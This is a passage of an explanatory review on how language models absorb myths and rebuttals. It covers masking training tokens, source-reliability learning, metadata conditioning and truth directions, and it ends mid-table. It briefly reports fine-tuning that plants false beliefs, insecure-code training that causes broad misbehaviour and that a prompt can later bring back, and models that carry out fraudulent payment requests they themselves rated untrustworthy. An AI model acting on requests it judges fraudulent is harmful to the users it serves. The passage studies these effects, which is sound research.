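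*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested this separation on a version of OLMo with 1 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model then used one of the names in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It learned less about the invented authors than it did with ordinary fine-tuning, but still learned most of it. It answered 20.8% of questions about them fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before fine-tuning.

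In a second experiment, the researchers continued OLMo's pretraining on four billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit comments. When they masked the toxic sentences, the model became better at recognizing toxicity than one trained on every token, and it generated less toxic text. This experiment resembles training on real threads more closely than most do, because it used Reddit comments late in pretraining. Masking myths would be harder, because developers would first have to know which sentences are false, whereas a classifier can spot an insult from its wording.

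Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the usual loss on unwanted tokens with −ln(1 − p), which grows as the model makes those tokens more probable. Ordinary training has no such direct penalty. The change reduced the use of names to 1.5%, but in the Reddit experiment it made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text.

Masking the label can matter, as well as masking the content. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers inserted an invented label throughout a model's training text. The model was markedly safer when they masked the label, so that it could learn from the label without learning to write it. They don't know why masking helped. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the model learned to write the warning labels every time.

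*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also found that labels can help, in this case when they appear in training prompts. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. A training prompt that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented this, while one that mentioned "evil" worked less well. After training, a suitable prompt could still bring out the suppressed behaviour. These results concern behaviour rather than factual beliefs, but they show that a label's effect can depend on a single word.

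A model that has learned to call a claim false may still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models false notices, such as fraudulent payment requests, and had them rate how trustworthy each notice was before a user asked them to act on it. The models carried out the harmful action for 27 to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model.

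The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the requested action. Afterward, the models took fewer harmful actions in a test on real scams and false claims from archives. The protection was weaker when the models didn't rate the message first, and in one model it varied between training runs. The models also did worse on some legitimate tasks. Unlike the immunization study, this one tested genuine requests. The results also suggest that a model could learn to reject the knuckle myth in conversation and still include it in a leaflet.

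### Rebuttals that a model reads in its prompt

A model can use the reasons in a rebuttal as soon as the rebuttal is in its prompt. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested how much the reasons add by having Qwen3.5-27B answer multiple-choice questions after reading a short note from someone else. The most relevant cases are questions that the model answered unreliably and had first gotten wrong. In one version, the prompt still included the model's original reasoning.

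| Note in the prompt | Corrected, first answer not shown | Corrected, first answer and reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 8.5% |
| The right answer only | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| The right answer with true reasons | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Reasons mattered most when the prompt already contained an argument for the wrong answer. A thread that defends a myth in detail is similar, so a bare denial there would probably be much less effective than an explanation.

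However, false reasons also changed the model's answers. On questions it otherwise almost always got right, the model erred 22% of the time when a note just before its reply gave only a wrong answer. Adding a persuasive false argument to the note raised the error rate to 40%, or 67% if the note came before the question. Attributing the note to an authority added roughly 10 points to the error rate for notes without arguments and 25 for notes with them. An assertive tone had a similar effect. The experiment covers one model, and Ni warns that models differ greatly in how readily they defer to others.

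Telling a model to correct misinformation doesn't reliably make it do so. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models given this instruction corrected only 48% of the misinformation in their prompts, although they had answered the same questions correctly when the misinformation was absent.

Models also have trouble when someone withdraws one of several reasons. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the priority. When the candidate who lost priority also had the highest score, the answer should have stayed the same, but the models were right only 46.7% of the time. When the answer should have changed, they were right 93.1% of the time. Writing out brief reasoning first raised accuracy on the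 unchanged cases to 74.5%.

The constructed thread could cause the same error. Suppose another commenter correctly points out that gas bubbles don't prove that cracking is harmless. The study still supports the conclusion that cracking doesn't cause arthritis, but a model trained on the exchange might reject that conclusion along with the weak reason.

Unlike training, reading lets a model see where a claim comes from. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared the two using Qwen3-8B. With an invented fact in its prompt, the original model treated the fact as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions. When it went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Models fine-tuned on thousands of documents about a fact presented it as something they knew. A tool that translates internal activity into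 words prominently showed words such as "false" and "wrong" when the original model dealt with the fact, but not when a model trained on it did.

But training can change this difference. After training on documents about 10,000 other invented facts, each introduced by a prompt that stated the fact, a model treated new facts from its prompt as its own knowledge in 86% of answers.

People also use claims they know to be false. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a paper on language models, cites 1994 work by Johnson and Seifert on this tendency, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Specific corrections can still work well, at least at first. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted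 each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Participants read the rebuttals knowing which claims they answered and that the first chatbot had misled them, so their situation is closer to that of a model with the whole thread in its prompt than to that of a model pretrained on scattered comments.

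## How a model learns which sources to trust

A model that trains on the knuckle-cracking thread also trains on medical journals, newspapers and encyclopedias, some of which deny the myth. Most readers would give a journal more weight than an anonymous comment, but the pretraining loss weights the two equally. Several experiments nevertheless suggest that models learn more from some texts than from others, and that they learn which texts to favor from the training text itself.

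The proposed mechanism depends on source signals, which are features such as a site name, style or spelling that predict how reliable a text's claims are. Suppose journal articles usually agree with the rest of the training text and prank posts often contradict it. Claims from journals then help the model predict many other documents, while claims from prank posts don't. After such training, a new journal article could change the model's answers more than a new prank post does. A model that had learned only that people write different things in different places would predict the myth in a forum and the correction in a journal, but its answer to a plain question would still depend on how often each version occurred.

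A model that weighed sources in this way could reject a myth that outnumbers its correction. Suppose, with invented figures, that forum comments are right 60% of the time and journal articles 95%, that their errors are independent, and that nothing else is known about the claim. If three comments assert the myth and one article denies it, the odds of myth to denial are

(0.60 / 0.40)³ : (0.95 / 0.05) = 3.4 : 19

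The denial then has an 85% chance of being true, whereas frequency matching would give the myth a probability of 75%. With eight comments, the odds become 25.6 to 19 in favor of the myth. Real commenters repeat what they have heard from each other, so their numbers should count for less than they do in this calculation. The calculation describes an ideal reader, and nothing in the training loss requires a model to perform it.

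### Random tags as source signals

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism with signals that had no meaning beforehand. The researchers took 4,000 famous people, wrote six questions about each, and replaced their names with random aliases. Short texts called definitions each began with a tag, a random string of six characters, and linked an alias to a person. The researchers then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

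| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: definitions | Link "xyz" to Cleopatra | Link "abc" to Socrates |
| Stage 1: questions and answers | Fit the definition: xyz was a queen | Contradict it: abc lived in the UK |
| Stage 2: definitions only | New aliases for new people | New aliases for new people |
| Test | Questions about the new aliases | Questions about the new aliases |

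Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model had to combine them. In stage 1, linking "xyz" to Cleopatra helped it predict the answers about xyz, while linking "abc" to Socrates made its predictions worse. Stage 2 contained no questions, so it didn't reward the model for treating the tags differently. Yet the model later answered questions about the new people better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. Its loss was practically the same on both sets of definitions, but it made more use of the ones tagged reliable. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

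The researchers describe the effect as small but significant, and it held across 20 runs with different tags and aliases. It was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. In that test, however, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen before stage 2, worked better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers don't know why. When they trained the model on the text of both stages at once, definitions with the reliable tag worked better. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that a model can rely more on a source with a good record than on one with a bad record, but not that it relies more on it than on a source with no record.

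The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was true. When the tags had no predictive value, the model ignored them. When the tags were right for 95% of people, the model adopted false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though questions in its training text contradicted the false definitions. If real pretraining works like this, a myth in a usually accurate newspaper could influence a model more than a forum user's correction.

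The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Part of the reason may be that the task requires knowing who Socrates was, and small models often don't. When models were asked for the name behind an alias, the effect appeared only if the definitions ended with the name. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which would explain this. On the other questions, a weaker effect also appeared when the tag came at the end. In a real comment, the signs of a good or bad source can come anywhere, including after the claim.

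Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced the effect in other language models, with questions about films and books, in a very small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, and in an image classifier. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a similar 2023 result by Berglund and colleagues, and explains both results as the model inferring from scattered documents which source is reliable. None of this work used ordinary pretraining text, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their reliance on toy data among the main limitations.

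### How a tag could change learning

The gradient, written *g*, gives the slope of the loss for every parameter and so determines how each training step changes the model. If the model takes a small step of size η on a definition, the loss on a question about the same person changes by about

change in question loss ≈ −η (*g* of definition · *g* of question)

The product in brackets is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so learning the definition also improves the answer. When the gradients are at right angles, the product is zero, and the model can learn to predict the definition perfectly without getting better at answering the question. This would explain how both tags could have the same training loss but different effects.

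Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment during stage 1, using definitions and questions about people who were not yet in the training text. The gradients were more closely aligned when the definition carried the reliable tag. The researchers suggest that this comes from training on small random batches of text, which favours parameter settings where the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. Larger batches weaken that tendency, and they also weakened the tag effect, which nearly disappeared when each step used almost all of the training text. But the model also did worse on every kind of question as batches grew, so the cause of the alignment remains uncertain.

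Another possible explanation is that the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag and learns to retrieve mainly those with the reliable tag. To test this, the researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity while it answered questions about an alias. With the usual word order, the probe couldn't detect which tag the definition had carried, or even whether there had been a definition. It therefore seems unlikely that the model retrieved the source and used it to judge the claim. The source probably affected how the model learned the claim but wasn't stored in a form the probe could detect. However, the probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so the first result may not hold for all text. If it holds for forum text, a model that repeats the knuckle myth may have no record of whether it learned the claim from a journal article or a joking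 comment.

### Formal style and correct spelling

Real documents differ in style, though they don't come with random tags. In *Formality is Favored*, Li and colleagues tested whether style matters when texts conflict. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two contradictory sets of facts, one presented in five biographies in one style and the other in five biographies in another style. They fine-tuned a model on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two versions in short, plain sentences. The preference score is the share of comparisons in which a style's version received the higher probability, so 50% means no preference. These are the scores for LLaMA-2-7B, with two of the five kinds of fact shown separately.

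| Comparison | Average | Birth date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |

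Much of the average preference for newspaper style over social media style comes from birth dates. For employers, the preference was very slight. A claim about what causes arthritis isn't much like either kind of fact, so these averages are a poor guide to how much style would matter for the knuckle myth. The score also measures only how often one version wins, so many of the wins could be narrow.

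The direction of the preference was consistent. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3% of comparisons, and two Chinese models did so in 57.2% and 60.1%. All four models favoured correct spelling, in 53.3 to 59.5% of comparisons. Larger Pythia models preferred newspaper style more strongly than smaller ones. Rewriting the test sentences in the style of a novel didn't make the models more likely to favour facts from novels, so they weren't simply matching the style of the question to the style of the source.

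LLaMA-2 also learned faster from newspaper and scientific biographies when nothing contradicted them, so these results don't necessarily mean that the model treats newspapers as more reliable. Formal prose may state facts more plainly, and misspelled words split into unusual tokens that make a sentence harder to learn from.

A further experiment gives better evidence that agreement with other text matters. The researchers began biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some of the people, they added biographies without a source and varied how often these supported each group's version. They then tested the model on other people, who had just one biography from each group and no added ones. When the added biographies had supported both groups equally, the score was close to 50%. When they had supported one group nine times out of ten,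 the model clearly favoured that group's version for the other people too. It even learned to favour one range of volume numbers of a single invented newspaper, divided at 1,000.

The same method also changed preferences the model already had. LLaMA-2's preference for newspapers over novels disappeared after training on text that supported both equally, and reversed when the text supported the novels nine times out of ten. Li and colleagues conclude that models favour features that signal agreement with the majority of the data. They lacked the resources to test this in pretraining, and they warn that results from synthetic biographies may not apply to real text.

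A model may learn to trust a source because it agrees with other text, whether or not that text is true. If most people repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a journal that denies it contradicts most of the text on the subject. The model should still learn to trust the journal, because the journal agrees with other documents on thousands of less disputed matters. A website that mainly debunks popular myths might not have this advantage, since it contradicts common claims on almost every page.

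Such signals vary less within one thread. The seven constructed comments are all informal and correctly spelled. The one that cites a study reads most like a newspaper or a scientific report, so its style would probably increase a model's trust the most, though the difference in style is much smaller than in the experiment.

### Credible names that made no difference

A later test on a much larger model found little effect from the apparent credibility of sources. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false claim, along with the same number of ordinary web pages. They then had another model, Claude, revise the synthetic documents in one of four ways:

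- It replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones.
- It replaced them with other fictional ones that sounded believable.
- It removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility.
- It replaced technical language with everyday language.

Changing or removing the names did not affect how far the model adopted the false claims. Rewriting the documents in everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, especially one that presented the model with highly technical descriptions. These revisions often made the documents more generic too, so the researchers couldn't tell which change had caused the reduction. Belief depended more on whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly.

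This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier studies. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a whole stage of training to show the model that one tag went with right answers. Li and colleagues put two versions of the same facts into one training set, so that a slight advantage could decide between them. Every synthetic document in the 70-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning text supported the same false claim, with no rival source beside it. That model could have favoured respected institutions only if it had already learned to do so in pretraining.

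The amount of text could also have hidden an effect of source quality. Li and colleagues used five biographies for each version of a person's life. With 40,000 documents, a model may adopt a plausible claim so fully that better sources make no difference. However, this wouldn't explain the result for claims that the model continued to resist.

The type of signal may also matter. Any writer can name a famous university, and people who spread myths often do, so the name may be a weak guide to whether a text agrees with other documents. The style of a scientific report is harder to imitate throughout a text. Only the revision that changed the style reduced belief, and the effect was in the direction Li and colleagues would predict. On this reading, a commenter who claims that "a Harvard study proved" the knuckle myth gains little from the name. To test this, researchers could train models on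 the myth in one style and the correction in another, swap the styles, and repeat the comparison with a few documents and with thousands.

### Site names in the training text

Developers could make the source explicit by putting the website's name before each document, but they usually discard it. The 2024 paper on storage capacity in *Physics of Language Models* tested the idea with invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, which the model saw 100 times each. The rest came from junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or never. The junk reduced the useful knowledge the model could store by a factor of about 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the junk only halved that knowledge, and when the model also saw each useful biography 300 times, there was no reduction.

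The paper compares this token to a site name such as wikipedia.org, and suggests that models could learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. But the useful biographies differed from the junk in how often they recurred, not in whether they were true. By that standard, a forum that repeated the knuckle myth in many different wordings could count as a useful source.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of site names in training on real web text. During the first 90% of pretraining, a line with the site name came before each document. The model could use this line but didn't have to predict it. The last 10% had no site names, so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240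 billion. On *TruthfulQA*, the test with the knuckle-cracking question, site names raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. The longer ordinary training raised it to 37.8%, so the gain isn't specific evidence that the model had learned to discount poor sources. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each site name with a random string, the average score was the same, which is further evidence against the idea that the model recognises reputable names. The model needed only a label showing which documents came from the same place. It may have learned which groups were more useful, as in the experiment with random tags, or it may have organised the text better without distinguishing sources by quality. The researchers propose both explanations and don't decide between them.

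Including a site's name in the prompt also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no site name, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A model that had learned a myth from one site and the correction from another might likewise repeat the myth or the correction depending on which site the prompt names.

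Later tests produced mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Adding full web addresses let a model reach the ordinary model's score after 60 billion tokens, but only when each test prompt included five solved examples. With no examples, the two models scored about the same. Scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format didn't speed up training, and the team couldn't reproduce the gains from Gao and colleagues' method. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough, but it also leaves open why such labels work.

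*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers a reason why longer prompts matter. Using artificial languages, it found that training with source labels makes a model worse at inferring the kind of source from a short piece of text. When the prompt is long enough for the model to infer this, it does better than a model trained without labels. A user who asks whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis provides one short sentence and no source, and labels helped least under those conditions.

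A site name could help a model learn more from a medical journal than from a forum, but it could not help the model learn more from one commenter than from another in the same thread. Every comment in a thread comes from the same site, so the myth and its rebuttals all carry the same site name.

### Sources and repetition in the prompt

The effect of source labels is easier to measure when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. The sources were invented too, so the models couldn't rely on the reputation of any real newspaper. The researchers measured a source preference as

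preference = P(answer | tables with sources) − P(answer | tables without sources)

and presented every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

Models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured a table with any source over one with none, and newspapers with a large circulation or users with many followers over less popular ones. The ranking largely held when the models could reply that the question had no answer. Since the sources' names were new, the models must have learned in training what government agencies and social media users are generally like. This shows that models can use a source signal when they read a text, but not that they learn more from the sources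 they favour during training.

Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set one government table against social media sources, which the models had favoured least, in three different ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift towards it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media version favoured |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30.0 points | Social media version favoured |
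| One table naming two users | 6.2 points | Government version still favoured |

Adding a second user had little effect unless the table appeared twice. A second copy of the table had nearly as much influence when it came from the same user as when it came from a different one. The models responded mainly to repeated text, not to agreement between independent people. If a search tool fetches several copies of a post about knuckle cracking, the copies could therefore outweigh a health agency's page. The two comments that agree with the myth in the constructed thread might have less effect, because neither repeats its wording.

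Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned one small model to give the same answers with and without repeated tables. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. They tested only multiple-choice questions, without step-by-step reasoning, on models that are no longer recent.

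Differences between real news sites have much less influence. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of 132 news sites had given a different number. Across nearly 670,000 trials, how much a model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false numbers but no better at favouring reliable sites. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026.

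The two studies are compatible, because the gap between a government agency and an anonymous user is much wider than the gap between two news sites. The models in the second study also started with their own answer, while those in the first had no prior knowledge of the invented facts. Both studies found that popularity matters. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use it as a substitute for trustworthiness. This would fit the idea that models learn to favor sources that agree with other text, since many websites repeat what popular ones publish.

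The effect is weak only partly because the models don't know the sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering again, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established reliability score. But changes in the models' answers correlated at only 0.46 even with their own ratings. *The SMeL Test* (2025) also found that models have difficulty discarding untrustworthy sources, and suggests that training with site names might help. In other settings, the source can have too much influence. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports cases in which a preference for a source completely overrode the content.

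Even a source described as unreliable can sway a model. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with another predictor's answer and that predictor's stated accuracy. Both models shifted clearly towards the predictor's answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%.

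## How context and post-training decide which version a model gives

A model trained on both the knuckle myth and its rebuttals can give either version, depending on which kind of writer the prompt suggests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only two kinds of writers and that they are equally common. When they discuss knuckle cracking, careless writers assert the myth 80% of the time and careful ones 5% of the time. If *r* is the probability that the current writer is careless, the best prediction is

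P(myth) = 0.80 × *r* + 0.05 × (1 − *r*)

A prompt that reads like the opening post of the constructed thread and includes "Everyone knows this" might be six times as likely to come from a careless writer as from a careful one, so *r* is 6/7. A heading in the style of a medical reference, such as "Habitual knuckle cracking: epidemiology", might be twenty times as likely to come from a careful writer as from a careless one, so *r* is 1/21.

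| Start of the prompt | *r* | Probability of the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 0.86 | 69% |
| No clue about the writer | 0.50 | 42.5% |
| Medical reference | 0.05 | 9% |

If the myth and the correction are the only possible answers, greedy decoding gives the myth after the forum post and the correction in the other two cases. Here the model has stored both claims, and the prompt affects which one it retrieves. A learned source preference instead affects how strongly the model stores each claim.

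### One model under six prompts

In their work on *TruthfulQA*, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same questions after six different openings. One was a list of ordinary trivia questions with correct answers. Another introduced a professor who avoids common myths and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and a third gave sample answers from a conspiracy theorist.

| Prompt | True answers | True and informative answers |
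|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Trivia questions | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Question alone | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Careful professor | 58.1% | 21.4% |

The prompt had a large effect on how often GPT-3 stated a falsehood, but much of the professor prompt's advantage came from answers that gave no information. Changing the prompt did little to bring out correct answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative stayed between 18 and 24% under five of the prompts and fell to 11% under the conspiracy theorist prompt.

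GPT-3 stated fewer falsehoods in the blog post and the chat than after the trivia questions, so informal prompts didn't always produce more myths. The trivia prompt was at a disadvantage because the researchers had used it to select over half of the questions, but the six prompts ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. Sometimes no prompt helped. When asked how long LSD can stay in spinal fluid, GPT-3 answered falsely as a blogger, as the professor and as the conspiracy theorist, changing only the length of time.

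### TruthfulQA then and now

To build the test, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. They list "nothing in particular happens" as a true answer to the knuckle question, which is a stronger claim than the studies described earlier can support.

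The largest models usually did worst. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that you can't see anything, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. To check whether their selection of questions had caused the trend, the researchers tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a separate family of models they had not used for selection, and found the same trend. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, for example by asking about chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies.

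Small models were also truthful partly because they said so little. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 37.0% of questions, but only 14.2% of its answers were both true and informative. For the largest, the figures were 20.4% and 18.2%. Larger models gave fewer vague or irrelevant replies and more definite answers, most of which were false.

Later criticism concerned the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which a model picks one correct answer from a list. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision procedure could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. For example, several wrong options are often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out is a good guess. *Judging by the Cover* found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, which gives a model another clue.

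Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar length and form. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the longer lists, and Evans et al. concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the extra options. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because guessing alone gets half of the two-choice questions right.

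The old finding about size no longer holds. According to Evans and colleagues, the most capable models now tend to score highest, and scores seem to improve with size even in recent base models. The best model in their comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. That model dates from 2024, so its score doesn't measure the far more capable models of late 2026. If the trend continued, current models should reject most well-known myths when a user asks about them plainly. Evans and colleagues also point out that developers may have used these or similar questions to guide post-training. If so, a correct answer about knuckles would be weak evidence that a model rejects a myth no benchmark covers.

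Plain questions are also an easy test. Some 2026 models still stopped giving correct answers about basic facts under conversational pressure, or gave the same answer to a question and its negation, as earlier sections described. A high score on a list of misconceptions doesn't rule out either problem.

### Grouping writers by truthfulness

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest how a model could learn to favour true answers even though nobody labels its training text as true or false. Writers who tend to be truthful may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, so the model can treat them as one group, which the researchers call a persona. The model infers from the context whether the current writer belongs to the truthful group and continues the text accordingly, even on a subject that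 this writer has never discussed.

Researchers gave *TruthfulQA* questions to Alpaca, an assistant made by fine-tuning an existing model. They trained a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true, using only the model's internal activity before the answer began. The probe's best F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. The probe did no better than chance when it used activity from the instruction that preceded every question, and it improved as the model processed more of the question.

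This fits the idea that Alpaca infers a kind of writer from the question, but the probe could also have learned which questions are hard. It beat chance in five of the six largest subject categories, so it wasn't relying on subject alone. But difficulty can vary within a subject, and a score of 65% leaves much unexplained.

The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't help with a question about climate. They fine-tuned another copy on false answers and, as a comparison, others on ordinary questions from two different collections. People graded the answers:

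| Fine-tuning | True answers, *TruthfulQA* | True answers, separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary questions, first collection | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary questions, second collection | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The large gain on *TruthfulQA* shrank to five points on the separate set, well within the margin of error for its 83 questions. Part of the gain may come from habits that suit *TruthfulQA*, such as opening with "no". The loss of truthfulness after training on false answers carried over to the separate set more clearly. The evidence is therefore stronger for a persona that gives false answers across subjects than for one that gives true answers.

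### Storing both answers

Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic equations from named sources, so they could control how truthful each source was about each operation. Every operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operation on 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. For every operation, truthful sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful sources used it at most 20% of the time.

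Some sources appeared with only three of the four operations. When the model had to complete their equations for the fourth, it gave true results for sources that had been truthful on the other three and false results for those that had not. In another version of the training text, each source was right about different operations, so there was no generally truthful group. The model then gave false results even for the most truthful test source, because the training source most similar to that one was wrong about the fourth operation.

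Just before the model answered, one probe could read the true result in 92 to 100% of cases and another could read the false result in 79 to 96%, whichever kind of source the equation came from. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation were right in less than half of cases. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and picks one to suit the source. If so, fine-tuning for truthfulness would only have to change which answer it picks, which could explain why a fairly small number of examples is enough.

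The equations were labeled with their source, but in real text a model has to infer a commenter's reliability from a few lines. Truthful people also don't agree on everything, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Their account works best for claims that mark a writer as generally unreliable, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Many people who are right about most things repeat the knuckle myth because they heard it from a parent, so a truthful persona might include it.

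### How a direction for truth can arise

The persona account doesn't specify which features the model uses. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that the model could do without stylistic cues, as long as true statements tend to appear near other true statements. As described earlier, their small models learned to be less confident after a false statement. They also worked out how a transformer, the usual design for language models, can do this with a single layer.

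Suppose that the model has stored the capitals of France and Italy, and that the text gives a capital for France. In simplified form, the layer adds up four signals:

− (country in the text) + (country that goes with the city in the text) + (city that goes with the country in the text) − (city in the text)

If the text contains Paris, the sum is − France + France + Paris − Paris, which is zero. If it contains Rome instead, the sum is − France + Italy + Paris − Rome, and no terms cancel. In the full model the cancellation can be partial, but a true statement always leaves a smaller remainder than a false one.

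The next step, called normalization, rescales the model's internal state to a fixed length. After a false statement, the remainder takes up much of that length, which leaves less for the signal for the next answer and makes the prediction less confident than after a true statement. Normalization also makes true and false cases separable along a single direction in the model's internal activity, which researchers call a truth direction.

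In Llama 3 8B, Ravfogel and colleagues found a direction that separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. Moving the model's internal state towards the true side at one layer tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after several false sentences, so the direction affects what the model writes. They tested only statements about which languages people speak, and they say their mechanism is probably one of several that could produce such a direction.

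The direction can also stop tracking truth during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying a scripted role-play about the spiritual power of chakras to one of Google's Gemma models. The measure of factuality stayed roughly the same on general questions but reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation, so that false answers registered as factual. A long thread in the prompt that defends the knuckle myth might have a similar effect on a question about knuckles without affecting questions about other facts. A probe trained on isolated statements could then be wrong about what the model represents.

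### Denials that a model represents but misreads

A model can also represent whether a statement is true but fail to use that information in its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with 748 pairs of negated statements, one true and one false in each pair. For example, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true because Bokaro is in India. The models had to answer "True" or "False", and Laubrock measured how much more probable they made "True" than "False".

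The results use *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well someone can distinguish two things from any general tendency to give one answer. Pick one true and one false statement at random. The AUC is the probability that the model leans further towards "True" on the true one. Then

*d′* = √2 × *z*(AUC)

where *z* converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means that the model does no better than chance, and a negative value means that it tends to lean further towards "True" on the false statements. With 748 pairs, the maximum is 4.54.

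This measure is useful here because the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two openly documented models, answered "False" to almost everything, so a simple count of their answers would suggest that they couldn't tell the statements apart. Yet probes on their internal activity separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The models' own leanings toward "True" or "False" were much less accurate. OLMo 2's *d′* of 0.80 means that it ranked the true statement above the false one in about 71% of pairs. Apertus had a *d′* of −0.88, or about 27%, so it usually ranked the false statement higher.

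| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
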